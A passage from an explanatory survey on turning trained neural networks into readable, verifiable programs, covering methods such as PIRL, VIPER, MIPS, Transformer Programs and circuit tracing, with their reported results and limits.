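| What will this program do with a given input? | Yes, by running it or following it by hand |
| Can it delete files or use the internet? | Usually, if the reader also checks the libraries it calls |
| Can it ever produce a forbidden output? | Sometimes, with a proof |
| Is this the rule the user wanted? | Only if the reader knows more about the rule than the examples show |
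| Why did the model choose this program? | No |
| What will the model write for the next task? | No |

Why the model wrote a program matters less if people review that program, freeze it and run nothing else, because the interpreter executes the code as written. It matters much more if the model keeps writing new code, as the agents for ARC-AGI-3 do while they play. Reviewing one of their programs gives little assurance about the next, and few people could read the programs as fast as the agents write them.

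A check like REVEL's can still limit what such an agent does, because the proof holds whether a network, a program or a person proposes the action. But the check requires a precise definition of danger and a model of everything that could happen next. Engineers can write both for a robot near a ledge, but nobody yet knows how to write them for an agent with access to email and the web.

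## Can a trained network be turned into a readable program?

Programs are easier to check than networks, but networks are often easier to train. Some researchers therefore train a network and then extract a program from it. They either fit a program that imitates the network's behaviour or translate the network's internal computations into code.

### Programs that imitate a network

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, or PIRL, used a network as a teacher in the TORCS racing simulator. They first trained the network to drive by ordinary deep reinforcement learning, and then searched for a program as follows:

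1. The network drives a lap while the software records the sensor readings and the network's actions.
2. The search tries programs similar to the current one, adjusts their numbers, and keeps the program whose actions are closest to the network's.
3. The new program drives a lap. It may get into situations the network would have avoided, such as heading for a wall, so the software records what the network would do there and adds this to the examples.
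4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the program stops improving.

Without a teacher, the search found a working program for only one of two tracks, and that program took twice as long per lap. Without step 3, the search reached its twelve-hour limit without finding a program that could finish a lap.

The finished programs were slower than the network, by 13% on the easier track and 45% on the harder one, but the researchers could prove facts about how they behave. For one program, they proved that if the engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings, the accelerator command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They also proved limits on the size of its commands, but these were too loose to be useful because the simulator already caps commands at its own limits.

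The programs also behaved differently from the network they were built to imitate. When two important sensors failed half the time, the network crashed after 21 metres on the easier track, while the program drove almost two kilometres. Because the program drove so much better in those conditions, it is a poor explanation of why the network crashes.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, which turns a trained network into a decision tree. The tree chooses an action by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the situation. VIPER picks training examples in proportion to the gap between the value of the situation and the value of the worst available action, so training concentrates on situations where a mistake would matter more. In Pong, almost any move will do while the ball is far away, but a wrong move just before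 it arrives loses a point. VIPER's tree for Pong had 769 nodes and played perfectly, as the network did. An earlier imitation method needed 7,967 nodes to play as well.

For a simplified version of Pong, VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes that never lost in 50 test games. A verifier then found a case in which the paddle wobbles and can miss a ball that starts near the edge of the screen. The extraction had introduced this mistake, since the original network didn't make it. After either adding one question at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer, the verifier proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. There was no comparable proof for the network, which might fail in other cases.

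A tree that a computer can verify may still be too large for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to VIPER's deep trees, and it clearly applies to the 9,757-node tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted for a simulated running robot. That tree may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees don't have the best balance of size and performance.

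### Equations from the parts of a network

Imitation treats the network as a black box. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) instead designed a network whose parts they could replace one at a time. Their graph network represents each particle in a simulation as a node. One small network computes a "message" for each pair of particles. The software adds up the messages each particle receives, and a second small network uses the total to predict the particle's acceleration. If the network learns physics as people describe it, the messages should correspond to forces.

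Symbolic regression can then search for each part's formula separately. If two parts each have a billion candidate formulas, this means considering two billion formulas instead of the 10^18 pairs in a joint search.

The messages were readable only when the researchers restricted them. When each message contained 100 numbers, the true forces explained less than 4% of the variation in the main numbers. When each message contained only as many numbers as the simulated space had dimensions (two or three), the forces explained at least 94% in all eight simulations listed. The researchers recovered many of the known force laws this way, though some attempts failed.

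They then used the method on a problem with no known formula, predicting how dense the surroundings of a clump of dark matter are from the clumps nearby. The extracted formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. To test how well it generalised, they repeated the process without the densest 20% of clumps:

| | Error on training data | Error on the densest clumps |
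|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula fitted the training data less well but was much more accurate on the unfamiliar clumps. This is good evidence that extraction can improve generalisation, although it is a single case. The difference in accuracy also means that the formula doesn't describe the network accurately. A physicist would probably prefer the formula, but it can't explain why the network fails on dense clumps, because the formula doesn't fail there.

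### MIPS: from a small network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process for small recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Their system, MIPS, looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly in testing. It then rewrites the weights in a simpler equivalent form, rounding those close to whole numbers.

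Next, MIPS collects the hidden states and looks for clusters. Suppose a hidden state is a single number that only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. Each value is 0.2 plus 1.5 times a whole number (1, 2, 4 or 5), so the network is probably storing that whole number. MIPS replaces the hidden states with these whole numbers, or with bits, and lists how each step changes them. It then searches for a short formula that reproduces the list and puts the formula into a Python loop.

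For adding two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which is enough for two bits. In outline, the extracted program is:

```
a = 0, b = 0
for each pair of bits c, d:
    new a = b xor c xor d
    new b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0
    output the new a
```

This is the method children learn at school, with `b` as the carried digit. The researchers used Dafny, a verification tool, to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including numbers longer than those in the tests.

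MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. In some of the others, noise or curved relationships in the network blurred the clusters, so the list contained a few wrong numbers and no short formula fitted it. In others, such as finding the most common number so far, the network stored information as continuous quantities, so there were no clusters to find. The researchers had excluded tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the score measures only the extraction.

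OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the tasks by writing Python directly and missed 13 that MIPS solved. But GPT-4 Turbo worked from one short example and had three attempts, while each MIPS training run processed over 40 million sequences, counting repeats. Extraction makes a rule readable after a network has learned it, but it doesn't reduce the number of examples the network needs. That is a serious disadvantage for few-shot tasks compared with searching for a program directly.

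### Transformers built to be readable

Transformers process all the positions in a text together, and their attention heads move information between positions. RASP is a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Its "select" operation chooses which positions to look at, "aggregate" combines the information at those positions, and other operations change each position separately.

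*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. This is the reverse of extracting a program from a trained network, but it gives researchers networks whose workings they already know, so they can check whether their interpretability tools identify those workings correctly. According to the paper, nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained transformers that convert exactly into Python. Each attention head reads particular named variables, attends to one position, and writes its result to its own new variable. (They also allowed a second type of head that counts.) Training therefore involves choosing among discrete options, which is harder than adjusting weights gradually.

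The programs were over 99% accurate on five of seven tasks, such as sorting and reversing short strings. They did much worse on longer inputs with more symbols, falling more than 50 percentage points behind ordinary transformers in the hardest setting. The researchers mainly blame the training method, because they could write correct programs by hand that training failed to find.

Exact conversion didn't guarantee readable code. One program for sorting up to eight symbols was about 300 lines long and relied on many rules of thumb. For example, one of its heads attended to a 1 when filling the early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones. A person can follow each rule and still be unable to tell whether the rules together always sort correctly.

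Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way. They first translated the whole network into a version of RASP. The translation is exact if one of the network's rescaling steps behaves linearly, but the resulting program can be enormous. They then removed every part that made little difference to the output. For one network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. The short program counts each character and outputs the one with the highest count.

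An extraction counted as successful if the program gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. The researchers trained the networks on inputs shorter than 50 symbols and tested them on lengths up to 150:

| | Networks that handled longer inputs | Programs extracted from these | Programs extracted from the other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 0 of 3 |
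| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 0 of 3 |

This suggests that some networks generalise because they have learned something close to a short program, which makes the two ways of learning a rule less distinct. The failures are harder to interpret because a network might contain a short program that this method can't extract.

### What researchers can recover from language models

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be reduced to a simple RASP program, because its training data is so varied. But they think it may contain short programs for particular tasks. Most research on large models looks for circuits, which are small sets of connected parts that produce one behaviour.

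*Circuit Tracing* describes a method that replaces parts of an 18-layer language model with a more readable substitute, then graphs how information flows through it for one prompt. Because the substitute is approximate, the graph includes error terms for whatever the substitute misses (*CodeCircuit*, 2026). The graph can therefore match the model's output on that prompt while leaving part of the computation unexplained.

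Researchers call an account of a network faithful if it reflects what the network really does. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this precise with two conditions. The account must predict what happens when someone changes or removes parts of the input or network. The network's training must also have prepared it for such changes, because otherwise a test may only show how the network behaves when it is broken.

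A common score for circuits compares them with the full model:

```
faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted model) / (full model − corrupted model)
```

Each term measures how strongly the model or circuit favours the right answer, so a score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. *Failure by Interference* (2025) reports such scores for models that close brackets in code. For GPT-2 XL, a circuit with ten attention heads scored 0.97 when one bracket was needed. With two brackets, a circuit needed 8,179 heads to reach 0.90, counting a head separately at each position. Both circuits also kept all the model's other layers. The two-bracket circuit may be faithful, but it is too large for a person to read.

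A circuit can also score well on two tasks even if the model uses a different mechanism for each. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on arithmetic scored 0.92 on arithmetic but 0.04 on identifying which person in a sentence receives something. A circuit found on an equal mix of the two tasks scored 0.92 and 0.84. Someone who tested only the mixed circuit could easily conclude that the model handles both tasks in the same way. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that even the second task alone has no single circuit, because the circuit changes with the wording of the prompt in all three models it examined.

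Some recent results are more encouraging. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of a model's own neurons can be as compact as those that rely on an extra network to find readable features. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. Their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar prediction error. Removing the circuits badly damaged performance, which is evidence that the models used them. But this method requires training a special model, so it doesn't explain the ones people already use.

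*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) is the closest attempt to express a language model as code. It gives a language model examples of an attention head's patterns, has it write Python programs that predict those patterns from the text, and keeps the programs that work best on new text. Fewer than 1,000 programs covered the heads of three models with up to about three billion weights. On simple stories, the typical overlap between the predicted and real attention patterns was at most 70%.

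The researchers then replaced a quarter of the heads with programs. In the best case, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16%, while performance on several question-answering tests was largely maintained. That is a strong result for readable code, but the other heads and layers were still neural. The programs also describe which tokens a head attends to, which is only part of what it does.

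### How the approaches compare

| Method | Match with the network | Coverage | Largest network | Performance given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIRL and VIPER | Similar actions in sampled situations | All decisions | A network that plays Pong from screen images | None in Pong, up to 45% slower in racing |
| MIPS | Same answers in tests | Whole network | Hidden state of up to 81 numbers | None on the 32 tasks it solved |
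| Transformer Programs | Exact | Whole network | A few layers | Over 50 points in the hardest setting |
| Huang and colleagues | Same answers on at least 90% of inputs | Whole network | Four layers with four heads each | Up to 10% of answers may change |
| Programs for attention heads | Typical overlap of up to 70% | A quarter of heads replaced | About three billion weights | Perplexity at least 16% higher |

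None of these methods gives a complete and faithful program for a large language model. Imitation can use a teacher of any size because it needs only the teacher's outputs, but it works only if a program of manageable size can perform the task. A program learned from the start avoids the question of faithfulness because the code a person reads is the code that runs, though it may still implement the wrong rule.

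### Does the program describe the network or only the tests?

An extracted program may match the network only on the data used to compare them. Suppose a network has learned the recolour-and-shift rule but returns any grid 30 cells wide unchanged. If the extraction uses only smaller grids, it will probably produce the correct two-instruction program. A reader would approve the program even though the network still had the fault. Extraction could make a flawed network look safer than it is, because a preference for short programs tends to remove rare exceptions.

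The best reply to the objection is to run the program and discard the network. It then doesn't matter whether the two agree on every input, and any proof about the program applies to the system in use. For example, the proof for Bastani and colleagues' repaired tree covers every starting position in their model of the game. An exact conversion, such as Friedman and colleagues', also answers the objection, because it leaves no differences for a test to miss.

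No extracted program can yet replace a large language model, and no exact translation of one is yet short enough to read. Researchers can test a partial account of how the model works by trying it on new kinds of input and checking whether it predicts the effects of changing the model. Each successful test makes the account more credible, but the tests could all miss a fault that appears only on rare inputs.
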